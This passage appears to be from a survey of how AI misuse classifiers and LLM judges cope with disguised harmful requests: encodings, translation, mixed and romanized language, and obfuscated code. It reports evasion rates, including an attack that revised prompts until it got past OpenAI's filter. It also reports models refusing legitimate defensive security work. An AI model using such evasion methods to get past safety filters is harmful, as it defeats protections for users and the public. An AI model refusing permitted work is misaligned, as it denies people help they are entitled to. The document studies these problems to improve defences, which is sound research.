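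Paraphrasing may not have removed every such advantage. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 helped choose which synthetic requests to keep. The two Claude models in the plain test did 19.6 and 12.2 points better on synthetic requests than on the rest, the largest gaps of any system. Effects of this size could reorder the systems near the top of a ranking, but could not explain why PIGuard flags harmless Base64.

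### The same attack on eight judges

BELLS-O reports recall over all harmful requests, including those a system would have missed without any disguise. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the disguise by counting an attack as successful only if the judge flagged the plain request but passed the disguised version.

The benchmark covered eight systems. One was Jev, a new kind of judge from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each answer to questions the developer sets in advance, and writes no text. Five were LLM judges, namely GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and three versions of the open-weight model GLM. The last two were the small classifiers Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. Every system received the same attack text, and the same policy turned its output into a decision. Only Jev and the five LLM judges received the encodings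 and the Chinese translation, because the small classifiers could not answer the same set of questions.

Of 100 plain harmful requests, Jev flagged 79 and the LLM judges between 79 and 89. The four encodings were Base64, leetspeak, look-alike Cyrillic letters, and invisible spaces between characters. Base64 was the most successful of the four against Jev, at 10%, followed by leetspeak at 9%. The look-alike letters never fooled Jev but fooled every other judge at least once. The Chinese translation had success rates between 8% and 14% against the six judges, too close together to rank them.

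Jev's 10% attack success rate in Base64 covers only the 79 requests it had flagged in plain form. It missed about eight of those, so it still caught about 71 of the 100 requests in Base64, a recall of about 71% rather than 90%. A weak classifier can also score well on this measure. One that flagged only ten of the 100 plain requests, and the same ten in disguise, would have an attack success rate of zero and a recall of 10%. The attack success rates are meaningful only alongside recall on plain requests, which Li and colleagues report.

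They also measured noise by sending each plain request to the judges again. Jev changed its decision 1.0% of the time, and the LLM judges between 4.8% and 8.6%. Some of the 8–14% success of the Chinese translation against the LLM judges may therefore be noise. Small differences on disguised requests in BELLS-O may also be noise. Its designers ran that part of the benchmark once, at the providers' default settings, and assumed without checking that repeated runs would vary as little as they had on plain requests.

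The translation test nearly produced a false result for another reason. In the first run, the model translating the requests silently refused 43% of them, which made Jev look much more robust than the LLM judges, with an attack success rate of 8% against 23–38%. The gap disappeared once the researchers retried the refused requests with a stricter prompt and other models until all 100 were translated. Safety training in the tools used to build a test set can distort the results, and this can be detected only by checking the disguised text itself.

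The most successful attack on these judges with harmful requests left the request in plain text and added a sentence narrowing it to a general account of why someone might do such a thing. It got past GPT-6 Astra on 56% of the requests Astra had flagged, compared with 9% for Jev. Li and colleagues point out that passing such a message is not necessarily a mistake, since an answer that gave only reasons would do little harm. They did not record what an assistant would have written.

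Jev was the most robust judge on harmful requests overall, but it also had the most false alarms, flagging 27% of harmless requests against 9–17% for the LLM judges. These harmless requests were designed to be close in topic to the harmful ones, so the rate on ordinary traffic would probably be much lower. They were also all in plain text, with none in Base64 or leetspeak, so the study cannot show whether Jev resists encodings because it decodes them or because it is strict with everything. Li and colleagues regard the false alarms as a trade-off for its robustness.

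Jev's advantage did not carry over when the judges had to identify phishing emails. Forged notes saying that an earlier check had cleared the email got 19–29% of flagged emails past Jev. The same kind of forgery had never worked on harmful requests.

### Filters before and after the model

Both studies tested their disguised requests on a classifier with no answering model behind it. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, ran attacks through a whole pipeline, in which the same filter checked both the request and the model's answer. They used 417 harmful requests, ten published attacks, seven answering models and six filters, and found that at least one filter could detect nearly all the attacks.

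The CodeChameleon attack, for example, scrambles the request and includes a short program for unscrambling it. The table gives the results with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the answering model. The last column gives each filter's false-positive rate on plain harmless requests.

| Filter | Requests caught | Answers caught | Got past both | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 10% | 59% | 41% | 5% |
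| Llama Guard | 39% | 85% | 13% | 6% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 38% | 0% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 100% | 51% | 0% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 0% | requests only | 100% | 12% |
| OpenAI o3, as a judge | 97% | 95% | 2% | 14% |

Llama Guard missed most of the scrambled requests, but the answers were easier to recognize, and only 13% of the cases got past both checks. Checking the answers as well as the requests is the main reason the pipeline results look better than BELLS-O's, although the attacks also differ. Their designers mostly tried to make a model answer, not to evade a separate filter, and many of the attacks leave obvious marks on the text.

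The "at least one filter" criterion is also easy to meet. Prompt Guard meets it for most attacks, but it also flagged every plain harmless request, so it wasn't distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The finding still holds without Prompt Guard, because OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose reasoning model, let through at most 9% of cases for any combination of attack and answering model. General-purpose models also handled most disguises best in BELLS-O.

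An operator has to choose filters before knowing which attack will come. Running several at once could cover more attacks, but their false alarms would add up. The other five filters each flagged between 5% and 14% of plain harmless requests. A service that blocked whatever any of them flagged would block at least 14% of such requests and possibly as many as 43%, or about 36% if the filters' errors were independent. Blocking by vote should stop fewer harmless requests. In the 2025 BELLS work, a vote among three general-purpose models reached 94% recall, compared with 90% for the best single model, and kept false alarms low, though the test used only 100 prompts.

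Other features of the study could make the filters look better or worse than they are. Xin and colleagues did not apply the attacks to their harmless requests, so o3's 14% false alarm rate may understate its rate on disguised text, and results from BELLS-O suggest that the difference can be large. The share of attacks that "got past both" includes some that produced no harmful answer. One attack never got a harmful answer out of the open model Qwen2.5, yet 27% of its attempts count as having got past OpenAI's filter. The published results also contain at least one impossible entry, in which InjecGuard caught none of the requests and 12% of the answers but let nothing through. The broad pattern holds across seven models and does not depend on that entry.

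### Small samples and fixed attacks

Several systems in BELLS-O raised no false alarms on its 300 plain harmless requests. By the benchmark's own statistics, that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.3%. Anthropic set its classifiers to refuse about 0.1% of ordinary conversations, and 300 requests are too few to show whether a system meets that standard. BELLS-O has only about 100 harmless requests for each single disguise, so zero false alarms on those is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.7%.

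High false-positive rates on disguised text may matter less than they appear to, because disguised requests are presumably a small part of ordinary traffic. If one harmless request in a thousand were encoded, flagging half of them would add 0.05 percentage points to a detector's overall false-positive rate. None of these studies measured how common such requests are. On a service where they are common, such as one for programmers, the same detector could be unusable.

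Averages over a fixed list of disguises also favor the defender. GPT-5.2 caught 84.4% of the harmful requests in the BELLS-O set of 6,406 prompts, but an attacker would look for a disguise that gets past the classifier and that the answering model can still read. An attacker can also try disguises that are not on the list. When Xin and colleagues let one attack revise its prompts until they got past OpenAI's filter, its success rate with the filter in place rose from 28.4% to 88.3%.

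## Tests across natural languages

Studies of language switching often merge three different changes, although each deprives a classifier of something different.

| Change | "The bakery opens at nine" | What the classifier loses |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into a language with little training data | Mae'r becws yn agor am naw (Welsh) | Most of what it learned about wording |
| Mixing languages in one message | The bakery abre a las nueve (English and Spanish) | Familiar phrases, though it may still know each word |
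| Writing a language in another script | bekari noytay khole (Bangla, in Latin letters) | Familiar spellings, even in a language it knows |

Researchers call a language with little training data "low-resource", mixing languages "code-switching" or "code-mixing", and writing a language in Latin letters "romanization". Ordinary users write in all three ways. About 250 million people speak Bangla, for example, and many of them romanize it online, so a filter that flagged all such text would block a lot of innocent users.

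### Refusals by answering models

In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach reported in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages weakened GPT-4's refusals. Other researchers then built MultiJail, a set of 315 English prompts with human translations into nine languages. In mid-2024, Yoo, Yang and Lee reported in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* that GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 13.7% of these prompts in English and 21.0% in Javanese. For a small Qwen model, the figures were 20.5% and 41.1%.

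Not all newer models follow this pattern. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families at different randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each of the ten languages, and GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million responses.

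The share of unsafe answers alone cannot show whether the model, the prompt or the language was responsible. Zhang and colleagues separated these causes with item response theory, which examiners use to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions from the same answers. Here a model "passes" a prompt by responding safely. For model j, prompt i and language L, the formula is

P(safe) = σ( α_i × [ (θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL) ] ),

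where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. The other symbols are:

- θ_j, the model's general safety
- δ_jL, how much safer or less safe that model is in language L than in English
- β_i, how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English
- γ_L, the difficulty that language L adds to every prompt
- τ_iL, any further difficulty of this particular prompt in this particular language
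- α_i, how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose α = 1, θ = 1 and β = −2. The model responds safely in English with probability σ(3), or 95%. In a language with γ = 0.5 and δ = 0, the probability falls to σ(2.5), or 92%. If this prompt also has τ = 2 in that language, the probability falls to σ(0.5), or 62%. That last drop would barely change an average over hundreds of prompts, but it could matter to someone who wants an answer to that one question.

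The answers alone cannot separate γ from τ, because adding 1 to γ and subtracting 1 from every τ leaves the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a rule of thumb to pick 40 prompts that behaved almost alike in every language, and held their τ close to zero. The fitted formula still predicted responses well in languages left out of the fitting, scoring 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

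Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English, including all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Grok models gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali (Bangla). GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as expected from the older work. The 22 are not independent, since several are the same model at different settings. On a second multilingual set, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, with eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones among them. Which models are least safe in English therefore depends partly on the prompts.

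Zhang and colleagues have no confirmed explanation for the prompt-specific gaps, but they report that these were most common in the languages with the least data. Excluding the 40 fixed prompts, 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder than in English after allowing for the general difficulty of the language, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps tended to involve theft and weapons, while gaps on abstract topics such as discrimination were smaller.

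All these figures measure how often answering models refuse, not the recall of classifiers. A Grok model's higher refusal rate in Bengali is not evidence that a filter placed in front of it can recognize harmful requests in Bengali.

### Classifiers on translated text

Tests of classifiers across languages usually report an F1 score, which combines recall R with precision P, the share of flags that are correct: F1 = 2PR / (P + R). A classifier with 60% recall and 90% precision scores 72, and so does one with 90% recall and 60% precision. A lower score in Thai could therefore mean more missed harm or more false alarms. Missed harm seems to be the more common problem. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that several guard models flag too little outside English, so their precision and accuracy stay high while their recall drops sharply.

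Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained PolyGuard, a family of guard models covering 17 languages, on 1.91 million examples. About three-quarters of these were machine translations from English, and the rest were real conversations with chatbots. They compared PolyGuard with other classifiers on English, translated and mixed-language versions of one dataset. The table gives F1 scores.

| Classifier | English | Translated | Mixed |
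|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 87.9 | 83.0 | 85.1 |
| PolyGuard, 0.5 billion parameters | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.3 |
| MD Judge | 83.0 | 42.5 | 74.1 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 73.3 | 63.8 | 68.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 67.4 | 62.2 | 66.9 |

MD Judge, which was trained mainly on English data, lost about half its score on translated text. The larger PolyGuard model lost five points and the smaller one lost twelve, so size helped too. Seven of the eight classifiers outside the PolyGuard family did worse on translated text than on mixed-language text, probably because mixed-language text still contains some English.

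A classifier can miss many harmful answers even in a language with plenty of speakers and training text. Lenin and colleagues found that their multilingual guard missed 4.6% of harmful answers in English and 22.2% in Hindi, one of the languages in its training data.

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) reports even lower scores in African languages. The test started with questions that 155 experts, including health workers, lawyers and religious leaders, in six African countries wrote to provoke bad answers. GPT-5 turned each question into a short policy for an assistant. Other models then wrote one dialogue in which the assistant obeyed the policy and one in which it did not, and Google Translate put everything into ten African languages. The classifier had to decide whether the assistant had broken the policy.

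| System (F1) | All in English | English policy, African-language dialogue | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven general-purpose models, average | 97.5 | 79.9 | 73.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| NeMoGuard | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

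The middle column is the most relevant to misuse, because an operator can keep its policy in English whatever language the user chooses. The general-purpose models lost almost 18 points when only the dialogue changed language, and another seven when the policy was translated too.

PolyGuard is the only system in the table whose score did not fall, but its scores are low throughout. If half the dialogues broke the policy, as the design implies, a guard that flagged every dialogue would score about 67, higher than PolyGuard's score in any column. PolyGuard, like Llama Guard 3 and NeMoGuard, also applies its own fixed categories, so some of its errors in English probably come from differences between those categories and the test's policy.

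The English and African-language columns also do not cover the same dialogues, because Abdullahi and colleagues discarded poor translations. This left 435 test items in Swahili but only 39 in Nyanja. Nyanja had the highest error rate, 44%, when everything was in the African language, but 39 items are too few to rank it against the other languages.

*CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) reports the most encouraging results, from a classifier trained on 13 languages to cover 100. Bansal and Mishra started from XLM-R, an encoder already trained on ordinary text in all 100. They translated MultiJail into every language, averaged XLM-R's vectors for each one, and sorted the languages into eight groups by similarity. Then they trained on translated safety data in one or two well-resourced languages from each group. The approach depends on representations that languages share inside the encoder.

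Bansal and Mishra tested the larger version on 11 low-resource languages that were absent from the safety training, using translations of six English test sets. Its average F1 ranged from 82.6 in Icelandic to 86.3 in Javanese, compared with 86.3 in English. Training directly on a low-resource language added little. On Assamese, a model trained only on Assamese scored 84.7, and one trained only on Hindi scored 83.9.

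These averages probably overstate the classifier's performance. Some of the six sets contain essentially only harmful requests, so flagging too much doesn't lower the score. JBB-Behaviors, as published, matches 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on similar topics. On that set, the larger version of CREST scored 78.1 in English, an average of 73.7 in the 11 languages, and 68.6 in Thai, barely above the 67 it would get by flagging everything. Both the training data and the non-English test data were machine-translated, so CREST may have learned partly to rely on features of translated text. It scored only 56.8 on one culturally specific set that was not translated from English.

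### Mixed languages and romanized text

Yoo and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to blend the ten language versions of each MultiJail prompt into a single query. The blended queries average nearly eight languages each. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers rose from 13.7% on the English prompts to 26.0% on the blended ones. Its rate of relevant answers, which Yoo and colleagues scored separately as comprehension, fell from 89% to 67%.

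Kumar and colleagues ran classifiers on these blended prompts. The larger PolyGuard's score fell from 94.1 on the English originals to 88.6 on the blend, and MD Judge's fell from 91.2 to 50.0. Llama Guard 3 scored 79.7 in English and 79.8 on the blend, still well below PolyGuard. The blended prompts all come from a set meant to be harmful, so the scores give almost no information about how often a classifier flags harmless mixed text.

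*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) most clearly separates the effects of language mixing from those of romanization. It presents each of 2,049 Bangla test prompts in three forms: in Bangla script, with about 40% of the words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu ones, and in Latin letters. Because the prompts are otherwise identical, any difference in detection comes from the form. The table shows the percentage of unsafe prompts that each system labelled safe.

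| System | Bangla script | Mixed | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 32.7 | 35.2 | 60.4 |
| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 32.3 | 62.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 |
| Six general-purpose models, average | 47.0 | 49.1 | 63.4 |

Mixing languages lowered the score in every row by two or three points. PolyGuard and IndicGuard, a guard for Indian languages, missed roughly twice as many prompts when the text was romanized. Llama Guard 3 did slightly better on romanized text but missed more than half the prompts in every form.

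Familiarity with the written form explains much of this. Kabir and colleagues trained a small classifier on Bangla script alone, and it scored an F1 of 87.2 on Bangla script and 39.4 on romanized text. Trained only on romanized text, it scored 80.2 on romanized text and 44.7 on Bangla script. Trained on all three forms, it did well on each and missed at most 1% of unsafe prompts. That miss rate probably won't generalize, because most of the safe examples came from product complaints fitted into fixed templates, which the classifier could have learned to recognize.

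A program generated the mixed and romanized prompts and nobody checked them by hand, so real users' spelling may be easier or harder to handle. Evidence from medical triage suggests that models do have more difficulty with romanized text. *Script Gap* (2025), a study of Indian-language messages, found that models wrongly called non-emergency messages too incomplete to judge 12.8% of the time in native script and 25.2% of the time when romanized.

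An operator could convert romanized text back to its original script before classifying it. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026) reports that converting with fixed rules recovered almost none of the lost performance on other Bangla language tasks. The rules reproduced the original text exactly in only 2–14% of cases, so a trained converter could do better.

Higher miss rates did not lead to a proportional rise in harmful answers. Kabir and colleagues also recorded how six answering models responded, then calculated how many harmful requests would have got through with each guard in front. With PolyGuard, the models would on average have helped with 19.6% of harmful requests in Bangla script and 22.5% when romanized, a small rise given that PolyGuard's misses nearly doubled. Part of the reason is that some models often failed to understand romanized Bangla. Without any guard, Cohere's Command A+ helped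 with 32.0% of harmful requests in Bangla script and 17.8% in Latin letters, while GPT-4.1 mini's rate rose from 44.2% to 53.0%. An attacker would pick a model like GPT-4.1 mini, so the average understates the risk.

### Errors that look like language effects

Mistranslation can remove the harm from a test prompt, so the test counts a miss when a classifier correctly passes the result. Zhang and colleagues found a MultiJail prompt in which "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 40 of 945 translated prompts as poor or unintelligible. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in prompt-specific gaps, but bad translations were over-represented among the most extreme gaps. Translation can also cause the opposite error by failing selectively, as when a translating model's silent refusals distorted the first run of the Chinese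 test by Li and colleagues.

A safe response may also come from a model that did not understand the request. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok and found that it had not understood the request in 2.2% of responses, too few to explain why it was safer outside English. The result would probably not hold for weaker models, given how Command A+ handled romanized Bangla.

The judge that grades responses may be less reliable in some languages than in others. GPT-5.2's safe-or-unsafe grades matched human grades 93–97% of the time on 300 responses, but native speakers checked only three of the languages, and evaluators used Google Translate for the rest. Three judge models disagreed on 17.7% of the 100 prompt-and-language pairs with the largest gaps and on 9.8% of the others. Some apparent language gaps are therefore probably grading errors, though judge disagreement and gap size were only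 weakly linked overall.

Some harms are specific to a place, and a test set first written in English will miss them. BanglaSafe, one of the Bangla sources that Kabir and colleagues used, draws on court records and news reports from Bangladesh and covers topics such as *hundi*, an informal way of sending money outside the banks. The six general-purpose models responded appropriately to 53.9% of BanglaSafe prompts in Bangla script, compared with 68–83% for prompts from the other sources. Translation from English can also carry over references, such as the FBI, that mean little to local readers. Native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12.

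A sound test would give the classifier the same items in every language and script, as Kabir and colleagues did, along with harmless controls in each form. It would report recall and the false-positive rate separately, and separately measure whether the answering model understood the prompts. It would include prompts written by native speakers as well as translations, and native speakers would check that each prompt keeps its intent. For *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, bilingual speakers corrected machine-generated mixed-language prompts, and the researchers checked samples from every batch for intent and natural mixing. None of the classifier studies here meets all these conditions.

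### Translating first or training on many languages

An operator can handle other languages by translating every message into English and running an English classifier. This requires only one classifier, and improvements to the translator help immediately. But translation adds a step to every message, and translation errors can cause misclassification because the classifier never receives the original text.

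In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built such a system for 132 languages. A language detector passes non-English text to a translator, and a 3-billion-parameter classifier evaluates the English result. On translations of the same 500 model answers, its accuracy was 97.2% in English and 70.4% across the 132 languages. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low scores in several languages to specific translation failures. Their translator was originally trained on 50 languages, and it scored about half as well on the others (19.1 against 39.7) on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation.

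The system did better when it could split a message by language. Upadhayay and Behzadan built 100 prompts, each with a question in one language placed between two safe questions in other languages. Translating the questions one at a time gave 83% accuracy, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3. Romanized text could be harder for any system that must first identify the language, but Upadhayay and Behzadan did not test this.

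More evidence supports training the guard itself on many languages. Lenin and colleagues trained one version of their guard on data in 17 languages, and its misses on a multilingual test of answers fell from 1,531 to 360, or from roughly 32% of harmful answers to 7%. False alarms also fell by about a quarter. But they had generated some corrective training data from the earlier version's failures on the same test, so the gain on new data is probably smaller. *MrGuard* (2025) reports further gains from training a multilingual guard to reason before it gives a verdict.

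The training data has to include harmless text in every language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that a guard can otherwise learn to treat a language or script as a sign of harm, and HaloGuard's training data includes both harmful and harmless examples in all 46 of its languages.

X-Guard's 70% accuracy and CREST's F1 of about 85 are not comparable, since the languages, test items and measures all differ. The available evidence favours multilingual training over translation, but the weak result for translation comes from a small translator covering too many languages. A stronger translator might close much of the gap, but none of these studies tested one. PolyGuard covers 17 languages, far fewer than a capable chatbot can handle, and an attacker needs only one language that the chatbot handles well and the guard handles badly. An operator could combine the two approaches by translating messages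 in languages its guard does not cover, or it could send those messages to a larger LLM judge.

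## Tests on obfuscated code and on requests for code

A misuse classifier in a coding assistant may have to judge either code or a request for code. The first requires working out what a program does, and the second requires guessing what someone will do with it. Most experiments with disguised code test how well language models judge code, and usually only how well they find security flaws, so the results are indirect evidence about detecting misuse.

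### Why purpose is harder to judge than behaviour

A program's code determines what it does, even if that is sometimes hard to work out, but the code often doesn't show why someone wants the program. A householder might want a program that lists every device on a network to find out which one is slowing down the wifi, and an intruder might want it to choose a target. Both could send identical requests and receive the same code, so no classifier that reads only the request and the code could tell them apart.

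The people this ambiguity harms are often security staff. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 exchanges from a student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 refused, deflected or gave only vague help in 12.2% of the exchanges. The rate was 43.8% for requests to make a system more secure and zero for requests to analyse logs. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

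The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. The words may not be the cause, since students who used them may also have wanted more sensitive help. There is stronger evidence that claims of permission increased refusals. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorized or on the defending team, but only 13.7% when the researchers removed those statements. The models may have learned that attackers make the same claims. Requests with both an attack word and a claim of permission had the highest refusal rate, 50%, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten of them.

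### One function and four kinds of disguise

Code obfuscation rewrites a program so that it looks different but behaves the same. This Python function adds up a bakery order and takes 10% off if the total is over 50:

```
def order_total(prices):
    # 10% off orders over 50
    total = sum(prices)
    if total > 50:
        total = total * 0.9
    return total
```

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, sorted 19 techniques into changes of layout, data flow and control flow. (They are a different group from the one that compared Jev with other judges.) A layout change removes names, comments or spacing:

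```
def f(a):
    b = sum(a)
    if b > 50:
        b = b * 0.9
    return b
```

Nothing in this version mentions orders or discounts, but the steps are as easy to follow as before. A data-flow change leaves the steps alone and disguises the values:

```
def order_total(prices):
    k = [7 * 7 + 1, 9 / 10]
    total = sum(prices)
    if total > k[0]:
        total = total * k[1]
    return total
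```

The numbers 50 and 0.9 no longer appear. Similarly, a classifier that searches for a telltale value, such as a particular file name, misses it when a program assembles the name from fragments.

A control-flow change rearranges the order in which the code appears. In the version below, a technique called flattening has turned a simple sequence into a loop that picks its next step by number:

```
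def order_total(prices):
    step = 1
    while True:
        if step == 1:
            total = sum(prices)
            step = 2 if total > 50 else 3
        elif step == 2:
            total = total * 0.9
            step = 3
        else:
            return total
```

The names remain, but the familiar structure of "add up, check, reduce" is gone. Virtualization changes the code much more. It translates the program into instructions for an invented machine and adds an interpreter to run them, so most of the readable code is the interpreter.

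Finally, a program can hand part of its work to another programming language. Here Python adds up the prices, and SQL, a database language, works out the discount:

```
import sqlite3

def order_total(prices):
    t = sum(prices)
    q = "SELECT CASE WHEN ? > 50 THEN ? * 0.9 ELSE ? END"
    return sqlite3.connect(":memory:").execute(q, (t, t, t)).fetchone()[0]
```

Li and colleagues count this as a layout change, although it does more than remove names, because a classifier has to recognize both languages and identify how the pieces fit together.

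Wrong names can be worse than missing ones. If the function above were called `count_loaves`, a careless reader would assume it counted loaves. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) reports that misleading names could confuse both people and language models and led the models to confident wrong answers, though models trained to reason were less affected. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 showed that it knew what a piece of code did but still repeated the wrong names planted in it.

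### Detection falls, and sometimes rises

Li and colleagues ran the broadest test of these disguises, using 565 programs with known security flaws. The programs were in C, C++, Python and Solidity, the main language for contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. GPT-4o wrote twelve disguised versions of each program, and 15 language models looked for flaws in the original and in every version. A model succeeded only if it named the right type of flaw.

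Disguising the code lowered detection by a net 0.8 to 2.8 percentage points, depending on the language. In 7.5–10.7% of all cases, a model missed a flaw that it had found in the original code, and in 6.4–8.1% it found a flaw that it had missed there.

Those drops look small partly because the models had found few flaws to begin with. In plain C code they found about 15% on average, so a drop of 8.4 points was more than half of what they had found. In Solidity they found about 58% and lost 10.7 points, less than a fifth. Li and colleagues call Solidity the language most sensitive to disguise because it had the highest raw rate of losses, but it was the least sensitive of the four relative to what the models had found.

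The type of disguise made a large difference too. The table shows the percentage of flaws that one of the models, DeepSeek-R1, named correctly.

| Version of the program | Solidity | C | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78 | 29 | 24 |
| Names replaced | 75 | 24 | 18 |
| Comments deleted | 79 | 35 | 20 |
| Machine-level code inserted | 74 | 28 | 10 |
| Part handed to another language | 80 | 16 | 7 |
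| Virtualized | 74 | 5 | 5 |

Across all the models, Li and colleagues report a success rate of about 80% for virtualization on C and C++, and about 75% for mixing programming languages. They don't define "success" precisely, but they appear to mean the share of previously found flaws that a model missed once the code was disguised. They suggest that both disguises work because the model has to follow two layers of logic at once, one of which wraps or generates the other.

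That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the same disguises barely affected DeepSeek-R1 on Solidity. Program length might explain the difference. The Solidity contracts averaged 35 lines and the C programs 256, and GPT-4o had to rewrite all of them. If GPT-4o accidentally dropped the flaw from a long program, the test would count a model's correct answer as a miss.

Li and colleagues argue that the gains arise because some surface cues mislead models. A reassuring comment or a sensible name can distract a model from a mistake, and without it the model may look more closely at the logic. The rise on C after GPT-4o deleted the comments fits this account. But some of the gains are probably due to instability, since a model that finds only 15% of flaws is often close to guessing, and almost any change to the text could change its answer.

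Another possible cause is that a model flags code because it looks odd. When Li and colleagues gave credit for reporting any flaw, replacing the names in C programs raised the score of one mid-sized Qwen model from 39% to 80%. Every program in the test had a flaw, so a model that flagged all odd-looking code would score 100%. The study included no safe programs, which could have shown whether this happened.

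### More false alarms

Böke and Torka (2025), in *Digital Camouflage*, did include safe code. They took 40 C functions, half with a known flaw and half without, and disguised them in the intermediate form that compilers such as LLVM produce while turning source code into something a computer can run. This form is lower-level than C but still readable as text. They flattened the code, split it up, added fake branches and replaced simple instructions with longer equivalents. Each model judged each function three times, and the majority verdict counted.

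| Model | Flawed functions caught, of 20 (plain → disguised) | Safe functions flagged, of 20 (plain → disguised) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17 → 16 | 5 → 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 → 16 | 8 → 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 → 18 | 8 → 14 |

After the code was disguised, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 0.800 to 0.525, almost entirely because of false alarms. It flagged 80% of the flawed functions and 75% of the safe ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished between them. Claude Sonnet 4's recall rose from 70% to 90%, but its specificity (the share of safe functions it correctly passed) fell from 60% to 30%.

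Böke and Torka nevertheless conclude that disguise makes models pass flawed code as safe. They are inconsistent about which class counts as "positive", and in one place they treat Claude's 90% as a share of the safe functions. If that were right, the table would have to be read the other way round, but their description of the scoring and most of their discussion support the reading given here. The study is also so small that one function changes recall by five percentage points. The models received the plain C source before the compiled form, and a real filter would not have that source.

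In *AttackonCTF*, Rostami, Singh and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in hardware. They wanted to stop contestants in a chip-security competition from using language models as a shortcut. The organizers plant flaws in an open-source chip design, which is written as code, and a model can find many of them by comparing the competition version with the original. Rostami and colleagues rewrote parts of the design, confirmed with a formal checking tool that it still behaved the same, and added harmless differences as noise. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 50 planted flaws.

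When the models received a list of differences from the original, full obfuscation cut detection from 83.3% to 54.3% and precision, which Rostami and colleagues call accuracy, from 67.2% to 15.5%. If each flaw counts once, the models reported about 42 real flaws and 20 false ones without obfuscation, and about 27 real flaws and 148 false ones with it.

Rostami and colleagues take this as proof that the models had been comparing texts and not analysing security. Part of the fall was to be expected, because a detector that works from a list of differences will report more when someone adds harmless ones. But a version given the whole flawed design, along with retrieved passages from the project and a catalogue of common weaknesses, did about as badly, with precision falling from 69.2% to 15.3%, which supports their view. Misuse classifiers normally have no clean original to compare against,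 so the result may be a poor guide to the size of the effect for them.

### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all the models in these three studies. The 2026 test closest to a repeat of them is in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026). It used flawed code disguised to get past either conventional scanning tools or a detector based on GPT-4. GPT-4 recognized 36% of the samples designed to get past the scanning tools and 12% of those designed to get past the GPT-4 detector. GPT-5 mini recognized about 95% of both, and GPT-5.4 recognized 91% and 89%. The newer models did much better, but nobody had tuned the disguises against them. Because all the samples were flawed, the scores also don't measure false alarms, which were the main problem in Böke and Torka's test.

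*Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) found that language models were worse at predicting a program's output when researchers disguised the code. The result combines four disguises: renaming, dead code, flattening and indirect function calls. The researchers kept only disguised versions that behaved exactly like the originals.

When models have to work with disguised code and not just judge it, stronger models cope better. Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, asked seven models to translate short programs into Python, then ran the translations to check them. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 92.9% of plain programs and 90.0% of disguised ones, while the much weaker CodeLlama-7B dropped from 57.1% to 48.9%. A user who sends disguised code to a strong model therefore loses little accuracy.

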